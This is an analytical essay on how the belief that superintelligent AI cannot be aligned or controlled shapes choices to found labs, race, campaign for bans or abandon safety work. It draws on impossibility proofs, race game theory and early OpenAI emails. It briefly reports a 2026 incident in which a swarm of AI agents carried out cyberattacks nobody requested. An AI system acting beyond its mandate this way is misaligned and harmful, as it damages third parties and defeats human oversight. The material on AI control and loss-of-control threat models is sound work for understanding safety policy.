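# How the belief that AI alignment is impossible shapes what people choose to build

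## What people mean when they say alignment is impossible

AI alignment is the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue what its designers or users intend. The problem arises because developers train modern AI systems instead of writing their goals line by line. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers until the system's outputs score well, and developers have only limited ways to find out how the system will behave in situations that training did not cover. *The Problem*, a statement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has studied the subject for two decades, gives the example of a system that passes an ethics test without having the values its answers express.

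Control is a separate safeguard from alignment. People control an AI system as long as they can correct it, restrict it or shut it down, whatever its goals. A bank uses both safeguards when it tries to hire honest cashiers and also counts the till every evening.

Most of the worry concerns superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly every mental task. Nobody has built such a system yet. Today's main training methods depend on people rating what the system produces, and people cannot sensibly rate a plan they are unable to follow. Some have concluded that superintelligent AI is beyond anyone's power to align or control. People have since offered that conviction as a reason to found AI companies, to link brains to machines, to speed AI up, to campaign for a ban, and to give up. Whether it really changes what they do, and in ways one could predict, depends first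 on what exactly they believe. The phrase "alignment is impossible" can stand for any of four things:

1. Impossible in principle: nobody can ever align or control a superintelligent AI, however long they work at it.
2. Not in time: people could do it, but they will not work out how before somebody builds one.
3. Inevitable: somebody will build superintelligent AI whatever anyone does to prevent it.
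4. Near-certain catastrophe: AI will almost surely bring about human extinction or something comparable.

Some people who say alignment is impossible mean that it can't be done in principle, and others mean that it can't be done in time. Both are forms of the impossibility belief. People often confuse this belief about machines with the inevitability belief, which is that companies or governments will build the AI regardless.

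### The argument that nobody can ever do it

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, has done the most to argue for impossibility in principle. He begins *On Controllability of AI* (2020) by objecting that computer scientists normally check whether a problem is solvable before spending money on it, but nobody had done so for AI control. He defines the control problem as how humanity can remain safely in control while benefiting from a superior form of intelligence, so "control" includes alignment. He deliberately considers the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself.

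The central argument proceeds by types of control, which Yampolskiy illustrates with a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop. Under explicit control the car stops at once, in the middle of the highway. Under implicit control it pulls onto the shoulder. Under aligned control it guesses that the passenger wants a restroom and drives to the next rest stop. Under delegated control it waits for no command and stops at the gym, because it calculates that the passenger would benefit from a workout. The reasoning then runs roughly as follows:

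1. Anyone with explicit control can give the order "Disobey!", and the AI violates an order whether it complies or refuses. So explicit control cannot be complete.
2. Under delegated control the AI's values must differ from ours, or its advice would be useless. So humans are no longer in charge.
3. Implicit and aligned control lie between these extremes and trade some safety for control, or some control for safety.
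4. So no type of control gives both safety and control with complete certainty.
5. Where extinction is possible, partial safety is not enough.
6. Therefore the control problem has no solution.

The "Disobey!" paradox proves very little. A taxi driver cannot obey that order either, yet passengers can still get taxis to stop. People want control so that they can correct the system or shut it down, and a self-contradictory order has no bearing on whether they can. Step 2 is stronger, but Yampolskiy grants that losing control need not mean existential danger, and that a system balanced between autonomy and human control could be very beneficial with only a limited degree of risk. The argument therefore depends almost entirely on step 5, which is a judgement about how much risk is tolerable when everyone's lives are at stake. Reasonable people may share that judgement, but it is not a mathematical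 proof.

Yampolskiy's second argument uses impossibility results from other fields. If controlling AI requires solving a smaller problem that nobody can solve, then nobody can control AI. He cites Conant and Ashby's result from control theory that the best and simplest regulator of a system must be a model of that system. He reasons that people cannot model a mind far beyond their own, so they cannot regulate one. The result concerns ideal regulators, though, and a crude one such as an off switch might still do some good. On the podcast The Great Simplification (2026), he summed up his case by comparing safe AI to a perpetual motion machine. He said safety engineers would have to build a "perpetual safety machine" that never makes a mistake, through any amount of self-improvement, hacking or contact with malicious people.

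### The reply

The results with the most mathematics behind them that people borrow to argue alignment is impossible come from the theory of computation. The halting problem is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input or run forever. Alan Turing showed that no single program can do this for every program and input. Rice's theorem extends the result to every non-trivial yes-or-no question about what programs compute.

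*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) applies this to AI. Let J be a judge function that returns 1 for an acceptable output and 0 for an unacceptable one. A model M is aligned if J(i, M(i)) = 1 for every input i. Suppose a verifier V could read the code of any model and correctly report whether it is aligned. An adversary could then write a model M′ that contains a copy of V and runs it on M′'s own code. M′ produces an unacceptable output if V reports "aligned", and only acceptable outputs if V reports "misaligned". V is wrong about M′ either way, so no such verifier can exist.

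That proof is correct, but people can easily conclude too much from it. In 2021, Alfonseca and colleagues used similar reasoning to argue that nobody can contain a superintelligence. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, objected that a similar argument would seem to apply to all programs, which would include the software that lands aircraft.

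Melo and colleagues point out that the impossibility result applies to arbitrary AIs. No verifier works for every possible AI, but engineers only have to certify the one they choose to build. They can start from a finite set of components that provably have the desired property and combine them only by operations that provably preserve it. This gives them an unlimited number of systems guaranteed to have the property. For example, they can add a filter to a model that always finishes its computation. The filter runs J on each output and substitutes a harmless dummy whenever J rejects one, so the combined system can never emit an output that J rejects.

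The weak point of this reply is that Melo and colleagues assume somebody has already written J, a computable function that separates acceptable outputs from unacceptable ones. They acknowledge that writing J is the main practical difficulty. The assumption is harmless for a chatbot that must avoid certain words. But for a superintelligence proposing a new industrial process, J would have to predict the consequences of the process, which is a large part of what made alignment hard in the first place. So the reply refutes the claim that mathematics forbids aligned AI, but leaves it unclear whether anyone can build an aligned superintelligence.

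In the newest version of the impossibility claim, *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) concedes the disputed point that the computational results describe worst cases and do not show that every restricted system is hard to verify. The paper still holds that a general guarantee across open-ended use is impossible. Großmann answers the objection that approximate alignment might be good enough by arguing that even a tiny failure rate produces many failures over millions of uses, that a system able to copy itself can multiply a single failure, and that competition may favour systems that drift from their original purpose. This argument about accumulated risk seems better than the paradox because it does not demand perfection, but its strength depends on failure rates and severities that nobody has measured for superintelligence.

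People who believe alignment is impossible can fairly reply that the burden of proof isn't only theirs. *The Control Problem*, a forum essay, recalls that the mathematician David Hilbert declared "We will know!" after Kurt Gödel had already constructed the first incompleteness theorem, and argues that no researcher has shown alignment to be "possible in principle" either. Neither side has a proof, so the mathematics doesn't justify certainty in either direction.

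### Possible, but not soon enough

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, has also called alignment impossible, but he means something different. In remarks that Yampolskiy quotes, Yudkowsky distinguishes between impossibility proved mathematically from stated axioms and "impossible" in the sense of "I can't see any way to do that". He says he always used the word in the second sense. Given 200 years and no penalty for failing, he would feel "very relaxed" about humanity's chances of solving the problem.

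Yudkowsky does not expect humanity to get the 200 years. In April 2022, in a post announcing a new MIRI strategy, ostensibly as an April Fool's joke, he wrote that humanity "isn't going to solve the alignment problem, or even try very hard". Kraus (2025) recalls the line in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review of the book Yudkowsky later wrote with Nate Soares. MIRI's reasons for pessimism are mostly the lack of time and of chances to learn from mistakes. Many of the relevant problems do not show up in weaker systems, so researchers may have to solve them on the first try that counts, and the work could easily take several generations. MIRI still expects that there are ways, in principle, to build AI without these problems.

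The difference affects policy and funding. MIRI wants governments to halt progress toward superintelligence until somebody can make it alignable. Yampolskiy said on The Great Simplification that a pause is not enough and that the ban has to be permanent. A donor who agrees with MIRI therefore has some reason to fund alignment research during the halt, much more than one who agrees with Yampolskiy.

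### Holding one belief without the others

Yampolskiy and MIRI both think that development can be stopped. When an interviewer asked Yampolskiy whether humanity could stop at simpler tools, he said, "Not doing things is very easy". *Open letter to doomers*, a forum post, also calls alignment impossible, "literally and completely", and concludes that opponents of artificial general intelligence should try to persuade enough people to stop it.

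A commenter under the same post holds nearly the opposite view. He doubts that anyone can still pause the race, given the economic competition behind it and the rivalry between the American and Chinese governments, but he doesn't call a pause impossible. He is more hopeful about alignment because a new idea in a technical field can suddenly change the situation. He says the chance of extinction is "unknown" and spends his time on alignment. The two argue at length, and each thinks the other's project is less promising.

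People often mistake the belief that stopping alone would change nothing for the belief in inevitability, which is the stronger claim that nobody can stop AI development. Yampolskiy describes the leading AI companies as reasoning that if one of them stops, the others will replace it and continue, so it gains nothing by stopping. That may be true even if all of them could stop together, which Yampolskiy says the United States and China should press them to do.

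People who mean that catastrophe is nearly certain usually express this as a probability. Researchers use the shorthand p(doom) for a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) gives Yampolskiy's estimate as 99.99%, Elon Musk's as around 20%, and Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's as 10% to 25%. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has put his at 10% to 20%, but has also said that anybody who offers such a number is "just making a wild guess".

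The highest figures depend on a condition that people tend to forget. Yampolskiy told The Great Simplification that his number expresses the impossibility of building a controlled superintelligence, so it applies if somebody builds one. MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of extinction above 90% without an aggressive policy response, and holds that such a response could prevent it. A listener who remembers the percentage but forgets the condition may conclude that nothing anyone does will change the outcome, a fatalistic view that neither source holds.

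People can also believe alignment is impossible without expecting doom. Großmann recommends monitoring AI's effects on society and making institutions more resilient, and never calls catastrophe nearly certain. In *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI*, Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026) present a proof that perfect alignment is unattainable. They accept this and propose keeping a variety of AI agents in competition so that none dominates.

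By contrast, Nielsen (2025) argues in *ASI existential risk* that the fundamental danger is the power superintelligence would confer, rather than loss of control over it. An AI that does exactly what its user intends could still help that user carry out a massacre. Nielsen does not call catastrophe nearly certain, but someone who took the argument that far would expect it even if alignment were solved.

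### Five responses and four questions

People have cited one or another of these beliefs in support of five kinds of action:

- founding a laboratory, so that careful people build the technology before careless ones do
- merging, which means joining humans to AI, usually through brain-computer interfaces, so that people stay relevant
- accelerating, or pushing for AI development to go faster, sometimes on the view that an AI which replaced humanity could be a worthy heir
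- campaigning for a ban
- disengaging, which means dropping safety work or ceasing to plan for the future because the outcome seems settled

None of these follows automatically. Yampolskiy, for one, thinks merging is hopeless too, because the human brain would become the slow part of the combined system and would eventually drop out of it. Whether a belief gives someone a good reason to act is in any case a separate matter from whether it moved them. People sometimes adopt a belief because it justifies what they already want or have done, which is rationalisation, and a belief that nobody has proved or refuted leaves plenty of room for it. Four questions, put to every case, help to tell a cause from a rationalisation:

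1. Was the belief on record before the act?
2. Which of the four beliefs was it?
3. Would other motives have been enough?
4. Did others with the same belief act differently?

Dates matter because a belief can only shape a choice if it comes first. If a founder first calls alignment hopeless in an interview five years after starting a company, the interview alone can't show whether the founder believed it at the start, but a letter or paper from that time can. Yampolskiy's campaigning fits this order. By his own account, he took almost a decade to conclude that nobody could control advanced AI. He published the argument in 2020, and in 2026 he was calling for a permanent ban. An early date doesn't prove that the belief led to the choice, since people can also talk themselves into a belief to justify what they hope to do later.

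Identifying which belief a person has expressed helps avoid attributing their decisions to the wrong one. For example, an executive who writes in a letter that a rival will build superintelligence anyway is expressing a belief that superintelligence is inevitable, and may be quite confident about alignment. Classifying that letter under "alignment is impossible" would make it seem that the executive founded the company out of despair about alignment, when the reason was fear of a competitor.

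Money, fame or an interesting problem may also explain what someone does. If these would have led the same person to the same act, the belief made no difference, however early and sincere it was. Yampolskiy raises this suspicion about his opponents when he remarks that some people "get paid really well to keep working on it". Outsiders can seldom be confident about what someone would have done without the belief. They can be more confident when the act required a sacrifice, because greed explains taking a lucrative job more easily than leaving one.

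A single case cannot separate the effect of the belief from everything else about the person, so it has to be compared with other believers. Yampolskiy, Großmann, and Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues all argue for some form of impossibility in principle, but Yampolskiy recommends a permanent ban, Großmann recommends more resilient institutions, and Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues recommend a population of competing AI agents. An opinion essay in Scientific American, *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence*, treats Yampolskiy's result as settled and uses it to argue against safety research itself. The shared belief cannot, on its own, explain these four different responses.

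## What the belief gives a reasonable person reason to do

People who believe alignment is impossible recommend such different things that each must be combining that belief with some other one. A simple model of the decision shows what else a person has to believe for it to be reasonable to build superintelligence, campaign against it or give up. The numbers in the model were chosen to make the arithmetic easy and are not anyone's estimates.

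### When building beats staying out

Imagine a founder deciding whether to start a company that will try to build superintelligence. Four quantities matter:

- a is the chance that superintelligence turns out safe if the founder builds it
- b is the chance that it turns out safe if a rival builds it
- q is the chance that a rival builds it if the founder stays out
- c is the value of a world in which nobody builds it

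If safe superintelligence is worth 1 and catastrophe is worth 0, building is worth a, the probability that the builder's own system is safe. Staying out is worth qb + (1 − q)c, where q is the probability that a rival builds, b is the probability that the rival's system is safe, and c is the value of a world without superintelligence. If c is larger than both a and b, building is the better choice only when q > (c − a)/(c − b).

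A founder with a = 0.10, b = 0.05 and c = 0.6 expects to fail but thinks a rival is only half as likely to succeed. If q is 0.8, staying out is worth 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.16, more than the 0.10 from building. If q is 0.95, staying out is worth only about 0.08, so building is better. The two options are equal at q ≈ 0.91. The table keeps c at 0.6 and varies how hopeless alignment looks.

| Chance of safety if the founder builds (a) | Chance of safety if a rival builds (b) | Building wins if q is above |
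|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.91 |
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.99 |
| 0 | 0 | never |

Pessimism about alignment is a reason against building. In the first three rows, the founder's advantage over the rival stays twofold, but the founder must be increasingly certain that the rival will go ahead for building to be the better choice. In the last row, building is worth nothing and staying out is worth (1 − q) × 0.6, so building is never better, and the two are equal only if a rival is certain to build.

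The companion site to Yudkowsky and Soares's book describes a world close to the last row. Its page *Isn't it smarter to rush ahead* argues, in reply to people who want the "good guys" to win, that it does not matter who builds the machine because nobody's good intentions would get into it. The page adds that stopping is possible. Someone who accepts both claims has no reason to start an AI company.

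The result depends heavily on c. With c = 0.2, the second founder's threshold drops from 0.91 to 0.67, and with c below 0.10, building is the better choice whatever rivals do. A person might set c that low after concluding that pandemics or nuclear war will soon destroy humanity anyway, or for a more personal reason. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, mentions people who hope advanced AI will greatly extend their lives, and for whom a delay that hardly matters to future generations could mean dying just before a cure arrives. But even a low c gives no reason to build to a founder who thinks a is zero.

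The succession view can also make building attractive, because it holds that a catastrophe is not a total loss if the AI that replaces humanity is a worthy heir. Suppose alignment is impossible, so a = b = 0, but the founder values an heir of the founder's own design at 0.2 and a rival's at nothing. Building is now worth 0.2 and staying out is worth (1 − q) × 0.6, so building is better once q exceeds about 0.67. If the rival's heir is also worth 0.2, staying out is never worth less than 0.2, and building loses its advantage. The succession view therefore favors building only if the founder also thinks the rival's AI would make a worse successor.

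Believing that alignment is impossible never by itself gives a reasonable person reason to build advanced AI. They must also strongly believe that someone will build it anyway, and either still have some hope of doing better than the rival or prefer to be succeeded by their own AI rather than the rival's.

Most people will never be able to build superintelligence, but they can try to lower q or raise b. With b = 0.05, c = 0.6 and q = 0.9, a campaign that lowers q by one percentage point adds 0.0055 to the value of the future, and research that raises b by one point adds 0.009. The better use of a career depends on which number is easier to change. For someone who thinks alignment is impossible in principle, b is fixed at zero and only lowering q can help.

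If b is fixed at zero and q at one, neither effort achieves anything. This is the only combination in the model that supports fatalism, and it requires certainty about both values. Even then, the model leaves out time, and most people would think ten more years before a catastrophe are worth having.

### How a belief in inevitability can make itself true

q depends on the decisions of other people, who are also estimating what the founder will decide. The model leaves this out and treats q as a fact about the world that the founder has to estimate.

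Suppose two laboratories both use a = 0.10, b = 0.05 and c = 0.6. If each expects the other to stay out, staying out is worth 0.6 and building is worth 0.10, so both stay out. If each expects the other to build, staying out is worth only 0.05. Even with equal chances of finishing first, building is worth 0.075 (half of 0.10 plus half of 0.05), so both build. The two cases differ only in what the laboratories expect, and in both cases they are right about each other. But when both build, each ends up with about an eighth of what it would have had if both had stayed out.

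Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but will settle for rabbits if they doubt that the others will turn up. People more often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing no matter what the other does. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a forum post by a philosophy teacher, calculates when one game becomes the other. If W is the gain from winning with a safe AI and D is the loss from doom, both measured against a world where nobody builds, then racing against a rival who has paused is worse than pausing once the chance of doom exceeds W/(W + D). That threshold is 10% if doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. At a 100% chance of doom, the game changes again and neither side can gain by building, as in the last row of the table.

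*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) finds a similar pattern in a more elaborate model, where two firms choose at every moment how fast to advance while safety knowledge improves at a steady rate. Whenever the leading firm's AI gets ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The paper mainly studies outcomes in which firms respond to the current state of the race. Among these, racing is the only stable outcome when the risk is low. When the risk is high, the only stable outcome is pacing, in which the leader stops and waits for safety to catch up. In between, both are stable, and which one occurs depends on the firms' expectations. The paper also finds that pacing is harder to sustain if firms can hide their progress for a while, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before the other responds.

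*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reaches a comparable result for two states that each choose to pause or to race, where racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. If both think losing control would be bad enough, both pause out of self-interest. If the harm seems small compared with the benefit of coming first, both race, especially when they are nearly level. In an intermediate case that Roussel and colleagues call "Trust", both would rather pause together, but each fears being the only one to do it. In another, asymmetric case, the leader pauses and the laggard sees a chance to overtake. This case is a problem for the optimistic reading of the stag hunt, because reassurance won't stop a laggard who wants to race anyway.

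All three models imply that fear of AI can restrain a race if both sides feel it. This puts the impossibility belief in tension with the inevitability belief. If every potential builder were convinced that superintelligence would kill its makers, nobody would have a motive to build it and q would be close to zero. Grace compares such an AI to other machines that nobody bothers to build because they are worthless to their makers. A person who holds both beliefs must therefore think that somebody else is mistaken about the danger, reckless, or willing to die for a small chance of winning. That is quite possible, since one such builder is enough. If ten groups could build superintelligence and each independently had a one-in-four chance of going ahead, the chance that at least one did would be 94%. But their decisions are not independent, because all ten would be affected by a treaty, a widely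 shared change of mind, or a widely shared conviction that the others are bound to build.

History gives some reason to doubt that q is near one. Grace lists valuable technologies that people have held back for reasons of safety or ethics, including human cloning, genetic engineering of humans, and a strep A vaccine whose human trials American regulators banned from the 1970s to the 2000s. Countries have mostly not pursued human genetic engineering, even without an explicit agreement, although it might have made them more competitive. These cases show that people don't always build valuable technologies, but they are weaker evidence about superintelligence, because no government expected a rival to gain lasting dominance from cloning.

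One laboratory's restraint may not change q much either. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three laboratories going from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. With numbers taken largely from a published scenario, the racing laboratories get there in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If all three follow the same rule on how much computing power goes to research, they take 69 months and the chance falls to about 4%. If only one follows it, its rivals slow down only partly, and much of the benefit is lost. The percentages depend on the scenario, but the comparison explains how a founder can sincerely be willing to stop if everyone did and still think that stopping alone would achieve little.

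### When nobody can stay out

The best-known formal model of an AI race, from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), gives teams no option to abstain. In it, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and each picks a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI succeeds. Here e measures enmity, from 0 (a team doesn't care who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

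Armstrong and colleagues then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own. If no team knows anybody's capability, including its own, every team chooses a safety level of s = μ/(en), or complete safety if that figure is 1 or more. With two teams, full enmity and μ = 1, the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. Halving the enmity between the two teams reduces the risk to zero. Raising μ also lowers the risk, because a team gains little by skimping on safety when skill decides the race.

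Armstrong and colleagues did not expect to find that the risk of disaster rises when teams know more about each other's capabilities. With two teams, full enmity and μ = 2, their formulas give no risk of disaster when capabilities are unknown, 33% when each team knows only its own, and 42% when every team knows everyone's. A team that knows it is weak takes more risks to catch up, and a leader who can see a rival close behind skimps on safety to stay ahead. This seems to conflict with Fudenberg and Koh's finding that hidden progress undermines pacing, but the two results concern different situations. Secrecy can reduce risk-taking among teams that will race regardless, while teams that have agreed to hold back need to see that the others are doing so.

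The main lesson for the founder in the small model is that a and b are not fixed. When a careful founder joins a two-team race as a third team, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%, assuming no information, full enmity and μ = 1. The founder has to count that added risk before claiming that another careful laboratory makes the world safer. Extra teams can lower the risk, however, when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal, because a weak and reckless team is then less likely to win. Enmity also changes the decision to build. If the founder in the first example regards a rival's safe AI as worthless, b no longer counts and the threshold for building falls from 0.91 to 0.83. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind a rival seems unacceptable.

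Armstrong and colleagues assume that a team can make its AI completely safe by going more slowly. Anyone who thinks alignment is impossible rejects that assumption. If precautions do not reduce the risk, a team that has decided to race loses nothing by dropping them.

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, goes further and argues that even the prospect of total ruin will not slow a race that has already begun. A catastrophe would hit the winner and the loser alike, so the harm appears in both players' payoffs and cancels out when they decide whether to wait. Players therefore deploy their AI even when they expect a negative payoff. Tan calls the conditions under which this happens the "suicide region". The region grows as the catastrophe gets worse, because the expected payoff becomes negative in more cases and players still deploy.

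The small model shows how this can be consistent with Roussel and colleagues, though the two seem to conflict. When q = 1, the founder only has to compare a with b, so even a slim advantage over the rival favours building, however terrible the catastrophe would be. Tan assumes that the opponent will accelerate, and points to this assumption to explain why an earlier model, which let the players choose whether to start racing, found that cooperation could be stable. The disagreement is over whether rivals can still be persuaded to stop.

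Events in September 2026 provide some evidence on that. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), called for slowing the development of AI capabilities. Murphy (2026) reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* that the heads of two rival companies supported him. Amodei committed Anthropic to only one step on its own, which was to let outside evaluators work inside the company. He proposed that companies, and then governments, coordinate to limit speed. On 29 September, six AI and chip companies signed an accord at the White House, whose terms Basu (2026) summed up in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." As Gan points out, the accord provides for safety audits but sets no limit on speed.

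Rivals who publicly ask for a joint slowdown are not acting as though the race were inevitable, but none of them had to give anything up to ask. Their statements fit the stag hunt, and what they signed would fit Tan's model equally well.

### The argument that safety work makes things worse

So far safety work has looked harmless at worst. The philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety* (2025), a paper subtitled *A Climb to Armageddon?*, argue that if failure is certain, safety work is dangerous. They imagine a climber who is sure to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will not prevent the fall, but it will let her climb higher first, so a kind bystander should refuse. The argument about AI has four premises:

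1. A safety failure will occur. For AI, Cappelen and colleagues suggest counting any event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we expect the world to be.
3. We expect AI to be more powerful at its first failure if we provide safety than if we don't.
4. If we expect an action to make things worse, we shouldn't take it.

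If alignment is impossible, we should not work on AI safety, because a company that fixes its AI's small faults can go on to build a stronger one. The argument doesn't apply to ordinary precautions such as sterilising a scalpel, which doesn't lead to more dangerous scalpels.

Cappelen and colleagues consider three kinds of reply. Optimists reject the first premise and hope that safety will improve faster than danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues answer that every safeguard depends on fallible people and devices, and that safety gets harder to improve as it nears perfection because it takes ever more precision, while doing damage takes none. If AI helps with safety, safety might keep pace with danger on average, but one bad fluctuation would be enough to cause a disaster, and the later it came, the worse it would be.

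Mitigators challenge the second premise by accepting that AI will fail and trying to limit the damage. Cappelen and colleagues answer that mitigation relies on the same fallible people, that some damage is irreversible, and that mitigation can encourage people to take more risk, as a cushion can encourage a climber to go higher. They concede that handles fixed to the rock are a hard case, because handles would make a fall less likely and also give the climber something to grab on the way down. Installing them might be a good idea even if she climbed higher as a result.

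Holists object to judging a policy only by the first failure. Some hope that people will learn from a bad accident, but Cappelen and colleagues reply that their own reasoning applies again to each new climb. Others think AI's benefits could outweigh even a final disaster, and Cappelen and colleagues reply that those benefits are too speculative to bet on. A third version of the objection is harder for them to answer. Suppose a terrorist plans to destroy a village, then a town, then a city, and you can save only the village. If you save it, the first attack will be the larger one on the town, but you should clearly save it anyway.

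The argument is weakest where it relies on people stopping after a small failure. The climber's small fall ends her climb, but a small AI failure need not end AI development. Suppose AI built without safety work fails early and does 2 units of damage, while AI built with it fails later and does 10. If the early failure makes people stop, withholding safety work prevents 8 units of damage. If they patch the system, carry on and suffer the larger failure anyway, the total is 12, so withholding safety work adds 2.

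The evidence on whether early AI failures slow development is mixed. Amodei cites a 2026 incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks nobody had asked for, with little economic damage, as one of two things that convinced him the industry must slow down. But the accord signed later that month did not limit the speed of development, and Tan predicts that such warnings will not stop a race because they do not change the prize for winning.

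Under a LessWrong post sharing the paper, *AI Safety*, one commenter finds the argument formally useful but notes that people seem to be rushing ahead without any promising alignment method. If so, AI will become more powerful with or without safety measures, and the argument's third premise is doubtful. Another commenter objects that the main safety measure many pessimists want is a halt. A halt would make AI less powerful at any later failure. Cappelen and colleagues list a ban on some kinds of AI research among the policies their argument might support.

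The argument also works poorly for the most extreme pessimists. In a footnote, Cappelen and colleagues accept that if damage has a maximum, their reasoning holds only until the climber reaches a height from which a fall might kill her. They doubt that AI has such a maximum, since there could be fates worse than extinction. But someone who expects the first serious failure to kill everyone, with or without safety work, cannot hope for a smaller accident and can only gain from delay. And someone certain that Armageddon will come whatever we do is like the person who can save the village. Cappelen and colleagues respond that nobody should be so certain, because a superintelligence might ignore us. This is a good reply, but it defends the argument by rejecting the fatalist's belief. The case against safety work is strongest for people who are certain of a disaster but think humanity might survive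 it.

### What to look for in the evidence

If people act on these beliefs for the reasons they give, their behaviour should follow a pattern:

1. Founders who cite the danger of AI should also have said at the time that somebody else would build it, and that they had a better chance of making it safe. The emails between OpenAI's founders are an obvious place to check. A founder who thought safety hopeless for everyone, and placed no value on an AI heir, would have had no reason to build.
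2. People who think alignment is impossible in principle, but that development can be stopped, should campaign for a ban and show little interest in funding alignment research. Those who only think time is too short should support both.
3. Disengagement should be most common among people who hold the impossibility and inevitability beliefs together. Psychological theories of fear and efficacy lead to a similar expectation by another route.
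4. Accelerationists should either expect AI to be safe enough or welcome it as a successor. If they call it uncontrollable, deny that it would be a worthy heir and still want it sooner, something other than the belief is moving them.
5. Builders who say they race only because others do should slow down when rivals make a credible offer to slow down too. If they carry on at the same speed, or find a new rival to cite, inevitability was probably a rationalisation.
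6. Telling people that superintelligence is inevitable should make hopeful people keener to build and hopeless people likelier to give up. An average across both groups could show no change at all.

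## Letters and founding statements of AI companies

Many of the private emails between the founders of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, are now public, so anyone can check what they believed about rivals and safety at the time. Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and several others started OpenAI as a nonprofit in December 2015. Musk left in 2018 and sued in 2024, accusing Altman and Brockman of betraying its original purpose. The emails came out through the lawsuit and OpenAI's replies to it, and the forum post *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* puts many of them in order.

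### How OpenAI began

Altman wrote publicly about the danger of superhuman machine intelligence before he proposed a laboratory. *Sam Altman's 2015 Blog Posts Machine Intelligence Parts 1 & 2* reproduces two posts he wrote in early 2015, when he was running Y Combinator, a firm that funds start-ups. In the first he called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought such a machine would more likely be indifferent than evil, and might wipe people out while pursuing some other goal, much as people wash their hands without wishing the bacteria ill. He wrote that it "may not be possible" for humanity to survive the development of such a machine.

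That sentence expresses doubt that comes close to a belief in impossibility, but Altman went on to write as though something could be done. In the second post he asked governments to monitor AI projects and require safeguards, and he hoped good regulation would "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys". Past a certain point, developers might have to work on computers cut off from any network, get a person's approval for each round of self-improvement, and let outsiders review their code. He expected such rules to catch accidents at best. He also wanted the first superhuman machine to have a rule against harming humanity, admitted that nobody knew how to give it one, and called for research to start immediately.

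On 25 May 2015 Altman emailed Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested that Y Combinator start a "Manhattan Project for AI", organised as a nonprofit whose researchers would still earn start-up-like rewards if it worked. Musk replied two hours later that it was "probably worth a conversation".

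The email plainly states the inevitability belief. In the model of the founder's decision, this amounts to setting q, the chance that a rival builds, close to one. But the email gives no reason to think the new laboratory would make AI safer than Google would. The plan Altman sent in June goes a little further. The laboratory would create "the first general AI" and use it for "individual empowerment", because a future in which many people share the technology "seems the safest". Safety would be "a first-class requirement", and a board of five would settle hard cases about how to use the technology. Musk replied, "Agree on all".

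In the same June email, Altman proposed holding back an open letter on regulation until the laboratory was under way. He thought he could then present it as the reflections of someone doing the work. Believing that AI is inevitable doesn't require this delay, and someone who believes it might want rules as early as possible. The delay was also convenient for someone about to start a laboratory. But Altman had already called for regulation under his own name, and in May he had promised that the project would support it.

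Musk linked his fears to his actions more directly. In an email of November 2015, listed in The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026), he offered to take time away from his other companies. If he really believed that AI might be the biggest near-term threat to human existence, he wrote, "action should follow belief". He wanted to call the laboratory Freemind, as the opposite of DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google had bought in 2014. In February 2016 he told Brockman that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be very bad news if DeepMind won, because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". Two months later he wrote that no one company or person should control AI's power, and added, "That is why we created OpenAI."

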